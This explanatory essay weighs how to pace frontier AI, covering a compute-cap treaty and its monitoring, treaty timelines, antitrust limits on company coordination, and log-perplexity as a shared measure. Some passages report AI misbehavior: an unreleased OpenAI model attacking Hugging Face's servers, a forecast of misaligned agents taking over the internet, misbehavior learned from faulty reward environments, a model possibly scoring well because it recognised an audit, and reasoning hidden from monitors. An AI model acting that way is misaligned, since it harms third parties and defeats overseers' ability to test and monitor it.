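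His group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. One deal the group has in mind is a draft that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop everyone from building superintelligence until the dangers had been dealt with but let people keep using today's safe AI.

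The main limit is on the computation used to train a model. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance and accept monitoring. A critic quoted by Hot Air says current frontier models take about 10^27 operations, so the cap is roughly a thousandth of what companies now use. It would halt frontier training, which goes far beyond pacing. Because better methods would gradually make the cap less effective, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

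Because the members would not trust each other, much of the design is about monitoring. They would move any cluster of computers more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where an international technical body could check how the owners used it. They would also monitor the factories that make the chips.

A hidden cluster just below that size would be of little use for breaking the cap. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40 percent of that, so 16 chips would need around five years to reach 10^24 operations. Banned research is much harder to catch because a few people can do it with modest equipment. To detect it, the draft relies on inspections, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

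Members would write the limits into their own laws. If a government broke the agreement, the others would normally begin with measures such as trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage the offender's computers, seize them, or destroy them by military force.

They could do the same to a state that had never joined, so outsiders would in effect have to keep to limits they had not accepted or risk an attack. No company pledge could deal with holdouts so thoroughly, but few governments would want to attack a country with nuclear weapons. The draft is much more plausible if every nuclear power with a serious AI industry has already joined.

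Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Hot Air. The hotline that governments have set up between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents is a much smaller step. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that resembles the draft in its aim but would apply only in the United States. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

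### A reason to obey

Scher's group and Amodei want very different rules, but they object to relying on published figures for the same basic reason. A measurement can show a company that it has reached a limit, but it doesn't give the company a reason to stop there if stopping would hurt its business. David Karpf, a critic of Amodei's, applies this point to the embedded evaluators. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that bank supervisors are effective only because they are backed by serious government penalties.

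OpenAI's leaders seem to see the difficulty too. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that shared standards are essential to keep cautious developers from losing ground to the rest. It also says that every frontier lab "should be willing to make" OpenAI's promise never to build superintelligence in a way that surrenders human control. But a lab may be unwilling, or may be willing this year and change its mind by next year.

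Still, the argument goes too far, because in an assurance game a company has reason to slow down when it learns that its rivals have. The better argument for law is that nobody can be sure the companies are in an assurance game, or that they will stay in one as the potential rewards grow. Governments can impose a penalty large enough to work whether or not they are in one, without first finding out what the companies want.

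But binding rules help only if they require the right thing. thezvi worries that xAI or Meta could easily game a risk assessment, and points out that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can judge models case by case, because scientists do not know how to reliably predict what a model might do. A license could then give official approval to a dangerous model. Regulators would have less to judge if the rules limited a measured quantity, although someone would still have to set the limit.

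Defenders of company-led measurement can reply that states break treaties and leave them. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice, which is about as long as Chinese AI developers need to catch up with American ones. Still, a state that leaves a treaty openly has to say so beforehand, which gives the others time to react, whereas a company can drop out of a voluntary arrangement by publishing its next figure late or not at all.

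They can also reply, correctly, that any treaty would need an agreed measure, so companies may as well start on one. But the measure companies find convenient may not be the one governments need. Scher and colleagues would limit computation because a suspicious government can count another country's chips and monitor how much power they draw. To check a log-perplexity figure, an inspector needs the model itself and must be sure it is the company's best. Lifland also prefers capping the computing power companies use for AI research to setting capability thresholds. However, log-perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a cap on computation misses, so a treaty might have to use both measures.

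Numerical thresholds in laws also become outdated. Hot Air's critic says that sample legislation from Anthropic defined a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 operations, a figure the European Union chose about three years ago, though current models take about a hundred times as many. California and New York use 10^26. An agency with the power to revise its thresholds, as Amodei proposes, could keep up better than a legislature, and much better than a conference of countries that must agree on every change.

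### Treaty time and AI time

The most serious objection is that treaties are too slow. These nine treaties on arms control and the environment took from under two years to more than three decades.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russian nuclear weapons) | May 2009 | February 2011 | under 2 years |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | December 1986 | January 1989 | 2 years |
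| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | November 1969 | October 1972 | 3 years |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | May 2012 | November 2016 | 4½ years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | March 1970 | 4½ years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| INF Treaty (medium-range missiles) | November 1981 | June 1988 | 6½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years |
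| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | January 1994 | not in force | over 32 years so far |

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. Counting the Montreal Protocol from 1982, when governments began work on the framework convention behind it, gives seven years instead of two. Even so, the median time for the nine treaties was about four and a half years. If formal talks on AI opened in January 2027, a treaty would come into force in autumn 2028 at the pace of New START, and in mid-2031 at the median pace.

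AI developers are worried about much earlier dates. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. That means between March and September 2027. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also gives 2027 as the earliest date for his possible avalanche of advances. Amodei told CBS that joint oversight by democratic governments "would be the work of years", according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. If these forecasts are right, even the fastest treaty on the list would have arrived too late.

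The forecasts could easily be a year or two too early, which would leave enough time for the quickest treaties. A slowdown could also provide that time. Amodei hopes that pacing might add a year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, about as long as New START and the Montreal Protocol took. Voluntary restraint would then be most useful for delaying those capabilities until a treaty could govern them, provided that governments used the time to negotiate.

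Domestic law can be quicker than a treaty. California's legislators introduced SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Congress has been much slower, and would also face President Trump's opposition.

Treaty negotiations also do not move at a steady speed. Talks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty stalled for years over how many inspections each side would allow on its territory to detect underground explosions. In July 1963 the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty, leaving only kinds that each side could monitor from a distance, and finished the text in under two weeks. New START went quickly partly because Russia and the United States could borrow definitions and inspection methods from a treaty they had signed in 1991. AI negotiators would have no earlier treaty to borrow from, and might spend their first years arguing about what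 to count and who may look at it, unless somebody had worked that out beforehand.

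## The case against letting AI companies set the pace

AI companies are well placed to work out in advance what negotiators should count, because they have the models, the data and most of the people who understand them. Some supporters of limits would still rather the companies didn't do this work. The American and Chinese governments reject the kind of slowdown the companies have described, and other critics think the speed of AI progress is the wrong thing to control. Competition law may be a bigger obstacle than any of these objections, since it could make it illegal for companies to agree on a limit.

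### Limits written by the people they limit

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) expects efforts to pace frontier AI to result in regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He grants that Amodei is sincere, and he agrees with him that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he notes that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revise them whenever they got in its way. Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so most of the new costs would fall on its rivals.

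Karpf also doubts that evaluators could stay independent inside a company that advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the employees beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited until both collapsed.

Antitrust critics also object to the companies' request for an exemption from competition law. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they also propose a way to structure safety talks until better leadership arrives in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He means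 that established companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors.

A limit on prediction error would be a poor way for the leading company to shut out competitors, because it would stop the leader first and let everyone else catch up. The safety milestone that developers must meet to pass the limit is easier to abuse. If it required a monitoring method that only two companies could afford, or that one of them had patented, those two would continue and every later arrival would be stuck at the limit. The risk of capture therefore lies more in who writes the milestone than in who sets the limit.

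Defenders of company-led measurement can also say that companies already set the pace and tell outsiders very little about it. Karpf could criticize Anthropic more effectively if he could see how fast its unreleased models were improving. Companies could also supply the measurements while someone else chose the limit, since OpenAI has not proposed a value for it. But the critics are right to worry that the industry's standard will come first. A government that later decides to act may adopt it because no other is ready.

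### Governments that do not want a slowdown

President Trump rejected the idea on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay. He called the danger of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes another post from that day, in which he claimed that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He also argued that whoever wins AI wins, and that the United States is ahead of China.

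Other Republicans made the same argument more calmly. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed to regulate, as The Independent News' *Trump dismisses AI safety concerns as ‘hoax’* reports. David Sacks, one of Trump's technology advisers, told companies to "go ahead and pace the frontier" themselves. Two weeks later, AI executives came to the White House to sign the accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The administration has therefore rejected a slowdown as national policy but has not forbidden companies to slow down, so voluntary measurement is one of the few pacing tools still available.

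China's state newspapers gave fuller reasons for rejecting Amodei's plan than the foreign ministry, which complained of fearmongering. *China Daily* called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The *Global Times* described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of AI governance, as quoted in Alberto's newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*. The charge had some basis, because Amodei openly wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead.

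China's complaint is mostly about who writes the rules and whom they favor. An American company cannot easily answer it while asking for tighter export controls in the same essay. A shared measure might offend less than a club of democracies, since a Chinese developer could publish its own figure without anyone's permission. (The two governments have also begun to talk about AI.)

The July hacks show that at least some of the danger Trump calls a hoax is real. He is right that Washington can already act against a company, as it did in June when it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. But an order aimed at one company doesn't establish when the others should stop. Winning the AI race is valuable only if the winner controls what it has built. According to Business Standard, Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked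 the government for help with international coordination.

Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues developers have a strong incentive to fix their models' behavior because customers will not buy a dangerous product. This argument applies well to a chatbot that insults its users, but less well to an unreleased model that breaks into another company's servers, because the victims were not choosing whether to buy it.

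### Institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan fall between the people who fear superintelligence and those who would change nothing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the timing of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how capable AI is. They take seriously the prospect that AI could automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence must follow. They recommend reforming institutions, and they call societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defense against AI risks. A hospital is more resilient, for example, if it has fixed its vulnerable software and can treat patients when its computers fail.

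If they are right, log-perplexity is too far removed from the harm. The same model could do a lot of damage in a country with badly protected hospitals and little in one that had prepared, yet its prediction error would be identical in both. Negotiators might spend years on a limit that reduced harm less than fixing vulnerable software would.

However, AI can cause some harms before institutions adopt it. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face in July was still inside the company. Resilience also takes time to build, and pacing can provide some of that time. Resilience and pacing compete for attention more than they contradict each other. Governments could even use a shared measure to schedule resilience work, requiring certain defenses before models reached a certain level. The disagreement would become much sharper if AI began to improve itself very quickly, because institutions would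 then have little time to adapt, regardless of what anyone had advised.

### Where cooperation becomes illegal

A court could stop companies from agreeing on a limit. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, of which agreements to limit output are a standard example, as illegal "per se", without considering their justification. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause has the same form, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

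The legal risk depends on how far the companies go.

| What companies do | Is there an agreement? | Likely treatment in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| Each publishes its own figure | No | Lawful, unless it carries out a hidden deal |
| They agree how to measure | Yes, on a method | Rule of reason, and usually lawful if the process is open |
| They exchange confidential figures | A court may infer one | Rule of reason, and possible evidence of a wider deal |
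| They agree on a ceiling | Yes, on how far to develop | Possibly illegal per se |

A company that acts alone does not break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because the offense requires an agreement, but plaintiffs can still try to prove one from public statements. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in California for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. They say the agreement formed largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed it (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July statement. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, only to companies agreeing to do so.

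Four executives publicly endorsing a vague idea is fairly weak evidence of a deal, especially since Musk said research was unlikely to slow. The evidence would be much stronger if all four companies had stopped training at the same log-perplexity a month later. A company that wants to be safe can publish its figures and its own reasons for stopping, and let its rivals decide for themselves.

**Agreeing how to measure.** The leading case on private standards is the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*. A fire-safety association was about to approve plastic tubing for electrical wires in its model code. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic tubing sued and won, and the Court refused to treat the vote as lobbying immune from antitrust law. It observed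 that competitors who agree on a product standard implicitly agree not to make or buy some products. Courts tolerate such standards because they can help customers, but only if experts judge the merits and interested companies cannot rig the process.

A method for measuring prediction error is safer than an electrical code because it does not exclude anybody's product. It would become more dangerous if customers or governments began requiring a particular score and the companies had chosen test text that suited their own models. Outsiders should therefore have a real say in the method. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggests that a standard-setting organization could handle safety within existing law. Another warns that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

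**Exchanging confidential figures.** In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, in which the plaintiffs say that Atlantic City casino hotels fixed room rates through shared software. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the judges found an unlawful agreement plausible because the hotels allegedly supplied current, nonpublic data, knew that their competitors did the same, and largely followed the software's recommendations, even against their independent interests. The ruling lets the case continue but does not find the hotels liable. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the California court that has the AI lawsuit, had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels in 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) argues that both courts cared about whether the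 software pools competitors' nonpublic information.

In the AI case, a mutual auditor would take the place of the software, and log-perplexity the place of room rates. Each developer would send the auditor a confidential figure, knowing that its rivals do too, and would stop when the auditor told it to, although stopping costs it money. The better this arrangement worked, the more it would resemble the hotels' alleged conduct, though judges may be more lenient about measurements of capability than about prices. Felstead argues more generally that the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists. OpenAI therefore has a legal reason to prefer open publication to a private exchange.

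If AI companies agreed on a ceiling, they would face the precedent of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". On that reasoning, AI companies could not defend a ceiling by proving that competition between them was dangerous.

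Lawyers disagree about whether this settles the matter. According to Clubic, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets companies restrict themselves where a legitimate joint project needs it. Lawyers at Holland & Knight similarly say that a court would view companies that invest together in safety research but set their own development schedules very differently from companies that promise to slow down collectively. Altman and Brockman's proposal for common limits fails that test, because the limit is the purpose of the agreement and not a by-product of another project.

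### What a lawsuit could cost

A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case collects three times the proven damage. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month for an AI service, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made a year of service worth 5 percent less. The subscribers would have lost $600 million, and the companies would owe $1.8 billion. The largest AI companies could afford that if they believed they were avoiding a disaster. An injunction would be worse for pacing, because a judge could order them to abandon the agreement.

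Plaintiffs would find it hard to get that far, because they have to show what they lost. In one recent case against Google, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that its search agreements had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available. A Michigan court also rejected the state's claim that oil companies had reduced innovation in energy, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026). But shared measurement might give future plaintiffs the evidence these plaintiffs lacked. If developers publish years of steadily falling prediction error and then all stop at an agreed value, an economist can extend the trend to estimate which models customers would otherwise have had.

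### Protections short of an exemption

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits antitrust liability for some joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason, and members that notify the government in time owe only single damages if they lose. The act also covers organizations that develop voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part in them. A joint project to design a log-perplexity test could probably qualify as a research venture. An agreement to set a ceiling could not easily qualify, because the act excludes most agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture.

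Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe what they plan to do, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like the four subscribers, though a judge may find the department's view persuasive. Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier lab that had concerns. As of mid-September, none had asked to meet, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

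The White House accord offers even less protection from antitrust liability. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a pledge. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

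Some AI companies have therefore wanted more. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by early October companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. They had not obtained one by early December. Congress does grant exemptions when enough members support them. In late September, the Senate voted 77 to 22 for one covering college sports.

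Antitrust officials from both parties say that the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, argues that the law never prohibited legitimate collaboration on safety. Woodward has pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks, and is considering an update for AI. Altman also said OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption to start giving people confidence in its safety work. Most of the Chamber's experts would refuse an exemption but welcome guidance.

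They are persuasive about sharing vulnerabilities, test methods and incident reports, but those are the easier cases. The 2014 statement covers technical threats, and Mondaq notes that it does not necessarily resolve whether competitors may coordinate their pace of development. Kanter's argument that companies can make safe products without coordinating depends on each being able to slow down alone, which the July signatories denied. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that orders developers to stop at specified thresholds. Companies obeying it would not be conspiring, so they would need no antitrust exemption, but the government would then set the limit.

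### Europe

European law reaches further in some ways. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically names agreements that "limit or control" technical development, which is close to a definition of pacing. Mayer Brown explains that even without a formal agreement, a concerted practice or an exchange of information can be enough. Companies can defend an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A pacing agreement might qualify if officials counted avoided disasters as a benefit to consumers, but its members would have to prove that it met these conditions.

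The closest precedent is the case of BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, which worked together on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust and then agreed not to clean it better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission imposed fines of about $1 billion. AI companies could drift into the same position if they agreed on one safety milestone and none of them tried to exceed it, though they would say they were doing the reverse, holding back a product to make it safer.

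The Commission accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, telling them that they could standardize the filler neck for the exhaust-cleaning fluid and discuss quality standards for the fluid. Developers could argue by analogy that they may agree on how to measure prediction error, but they would have no similar assurance about agreeing on how far to reduce it.

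## Can progress be measured in a way that compares companies?

Before AI companies can agree on how far to reduce prediction error, they need figures that mean the same thing at every company, which they currently lack. OpenAI reports a loss, or prediction error, of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic reports about a third of that, 0.237, for Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. Yet the two models score 176.4 and 179.4 on an index of general capability that Anthropic maintains, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's reply to OpenAI.

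### What prediction error measures

At each point in a text, a base model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its error at that point is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next and ln is the natural logarithm. The error is 0 if p is 1, about 0.69 if p is 0.5, and about 4.6 if p is 0.01.

Cross-entropy loss is the average of these errors over all N tokens in the test text:

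L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. Perplexity is e^L, so log-perplexity and cross-entropy loss are the same number.

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The errors are 0.105, 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, which average 0.602. Perplexity is e^0.602, or about 1.83, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 1.83 equally likely tokens. More than half of the total error came from the third token, which had a probability of only 0.25.

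A good predictor can also be used to compress text, because a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. The four tokens above would take about 3.5 bits in total. This is why Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. Compressed size is useful for comparing companies because it doesn't depend on how each company divides the text into tokens.

### OpenAI's series

Pachocki measured OpenAI's base models on a sample of company code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. Four of the measurements are below, each with the abilities he associates with it.

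| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | New results in mathematics |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | Not stated |

He also associates losses below 0.8 with a leap in cybersecurity. The next abilities he expects, at 0.68 to 0.70, would arrive at a perplexity of about 2, when a model is on average as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss. (Nothing special happens at 2. It is just easier to picture.)

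Pretraining loss hardly changed for years. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the loss series, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A few models in one year aren't enough to estimate this ratio very precisely, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

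The two rates give very different amounts of warning. At the recent rate, a company at 0.732 would reach 0.70 in two and a half months, around February 2027, and 0.68 in four months, around March. At the older rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and well over two years to reach 0.68.

Whether the recent rate will last depends on what caused it. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. On this account, the drop comes from OpenAI catching up to where it should have been, and will end when the backlog is used up. OpenAI gives a similar explanation, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation,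 although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

Anthropic's curve also became steeper in 2026, which a delay at OpenAI alone would not explain. Both companies may have bought a lot of computing power at about the same time, or AI may have been helping both. The published losses aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, so a forecast that extends the steep line deserves less confidence than the close fit suggests.

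The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph may be an artifact of OpenAI's measurement method. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. A small sample should add more error to each model's score than to the differences between models, since every model predicts the same text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it built GPT-4o in 2024, and may not have corrected for that. The change could distort comparisons between GPT-4 and its successors, but it came too early to explain a drop in 2026.

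### From tokens to bytes

Companies that divide text differently will get different losses even if their models predict equally well. A model with longer tokens has fewer predictions to make, and each is harder, so its error per token tends to be higher. Dividing by length removes this effect:

bits per byte = L ÷ (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts nats to bits. For example, two companies might test their models on the same file of 1.2 million bytes. Company A's tokens average 4.0 bytes, so its model makes 300,000 predictions, with an average loss of 0.80 nats per prediction. Company B's tokens average 4.8 bytes, so its model makes 250,000 predictions, with an average loss of 0.90 nats.

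| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token (nats) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Total loss (nats) | 240,000 | 225,000 |
| Compressed file (bytes) | about 43,300 | about 40,600 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.271 |

Company B has the better model despite its worse score per token. If the two companies had agreed to stop at 0.85 nats per token, Company A would have had to stop, while Company B could have continued.

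Microsoft didn't need to convert its first figure because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. For future reports, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested using bits per byte. Anthropic measured its models on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights.

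The difference in units alone could explain much of the difference in height between the two companies' curves. If OpenAI's tokens averaged four bytes on its own code, its 0.761 would be about 0.27 bits per byte, which is in the same range as Anthropic's numbers. The curves also have very similar shapes. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, loss fell by 16 percent from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and by 15 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. With each company's best unreleased model included, both falls are about 19 percent. This is decent evidence that neither company has pulled far ahead in pretraining, but it could not support a limit, because equal percentage falls on different texts may not reflect equal improvements.

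### Which text, and who has seen it

Converting to bytes gives companies a common unit, but the results still depend on the test text. A model trained mostly on code will predict code well and may do worse on legal contracts or Chinese novels, so the choice of text can decide which of two companies appears to be ahead. Pachocki had this problem with his own company's models. He left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the series because, given their training data, their skill at predicting code is a poor measure of their general abilities.

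OpenAI's choice makes sense for OpenAI, whose staff rely on this test more than any other to judge pretraining. It would be an odd common test, because rivals would be trying to predict the habits of one company's programmers, and that company would have the most similar code to train on.

Leakage is a related danger. If some of the test text gets into a model's training data, the model can recall it instead of predicting it. A small leak is enough to matter. Suppose a model had memorized 4 percent of the text perfectly and predicted the rest as before. Its loss would fall by about 4 percent, from 0.761 to roughly 0.73, which is as large as the whole difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's unreleased model. (That difference probably has better explanations.)

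Text from a private codebase is less likely to leak into training data than text from a public website. But programmers copy and revise their own work. If OpenAI trained a later model on newer versions of files in the test, the training data would include near-copies of the answers, even if nobody had broken a rule. A shared test is harder to keep secret, because the text could leak into training data from any company that receives it.

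### Gains that loss does not show

The most damaging objection to using loss as a limit is that companies can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. Kaplan lists this first among three drawbacks and supports it with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number.

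| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Reinforcement learning and longer thinking made the reasoning models o1 and o3 15 and 22 points more capable than GPT-4o, with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable than GPT-4.5.

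Loss and the index also diverge over time. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that the best score began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In 2026 loss fell several times faster than before, but METR saw no comparable acceleration in the index, according to 机器之心. A government that watched only loss would have missed the 2024 speed-up and might have overestimated the one in 2026.

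Defenders of loss can reply that OpenAI never proposed using it alone, and that a company can measure it on a base model before reinforcement learning begins, which is when Kaplan thinks some of the risks arise. A warning at that stage is useful even if it doesn't cover what the company does next. This is a good argument for using loss as a pacing signal to look more closely, but a much weaker one for using it as a limit, because a company at the limit would know exactly which kind of progress was still allowed.

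Kaplan expects that companies unable to improve their base models would take that route, starting from smaller, cheaper ones and applying very intensive reinforcement learning. They might even slip ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage. He thinks this would be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and if one of them rewards the wrong thing, intensive training amplifies the fault. Some of the misbehavior Anthropic recently reported came from faulty environments.

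As evidence that strong base models are safer, Kaplan offers automated alignment audits of four Claude models that went through later training together. Misbehavior scores (lower is better) fall as the base model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have scored lowest because it was better at recognizing an audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right given that it covers only four models from one company.

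Pachocki has almost the reverse worry, that stronger base models will do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it. Kaplan accepts the facts behind this and adds that his own company's Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what appears in its written reasoning better than earlier models could. But he expects that developers can strengthen the models that monitor for misbehavior at the same rate. They disagree about whether a very good predictor is harder to supervise than a weaker one that has had a great deal of reward training. Building two equally capable models, one by each route, and auditing both would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

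### An unknown minimum

No model can get a loss of zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. When a programmer chooses between two equally likely variable names, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.69 nats on that choice. The lowest possible loss depends on the text, and nobody knows what it is for OpenAI's code.

It is hard to tell how much progress a fall in loss represents without knowing the lowest loss a model could reach. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 with GPT-4o to 0.732 with the unreleased November model. If the minimum were 0.3, the company would have removed 28 percent of the removable error. If it were 0.6, the company would have removed 57 percent.

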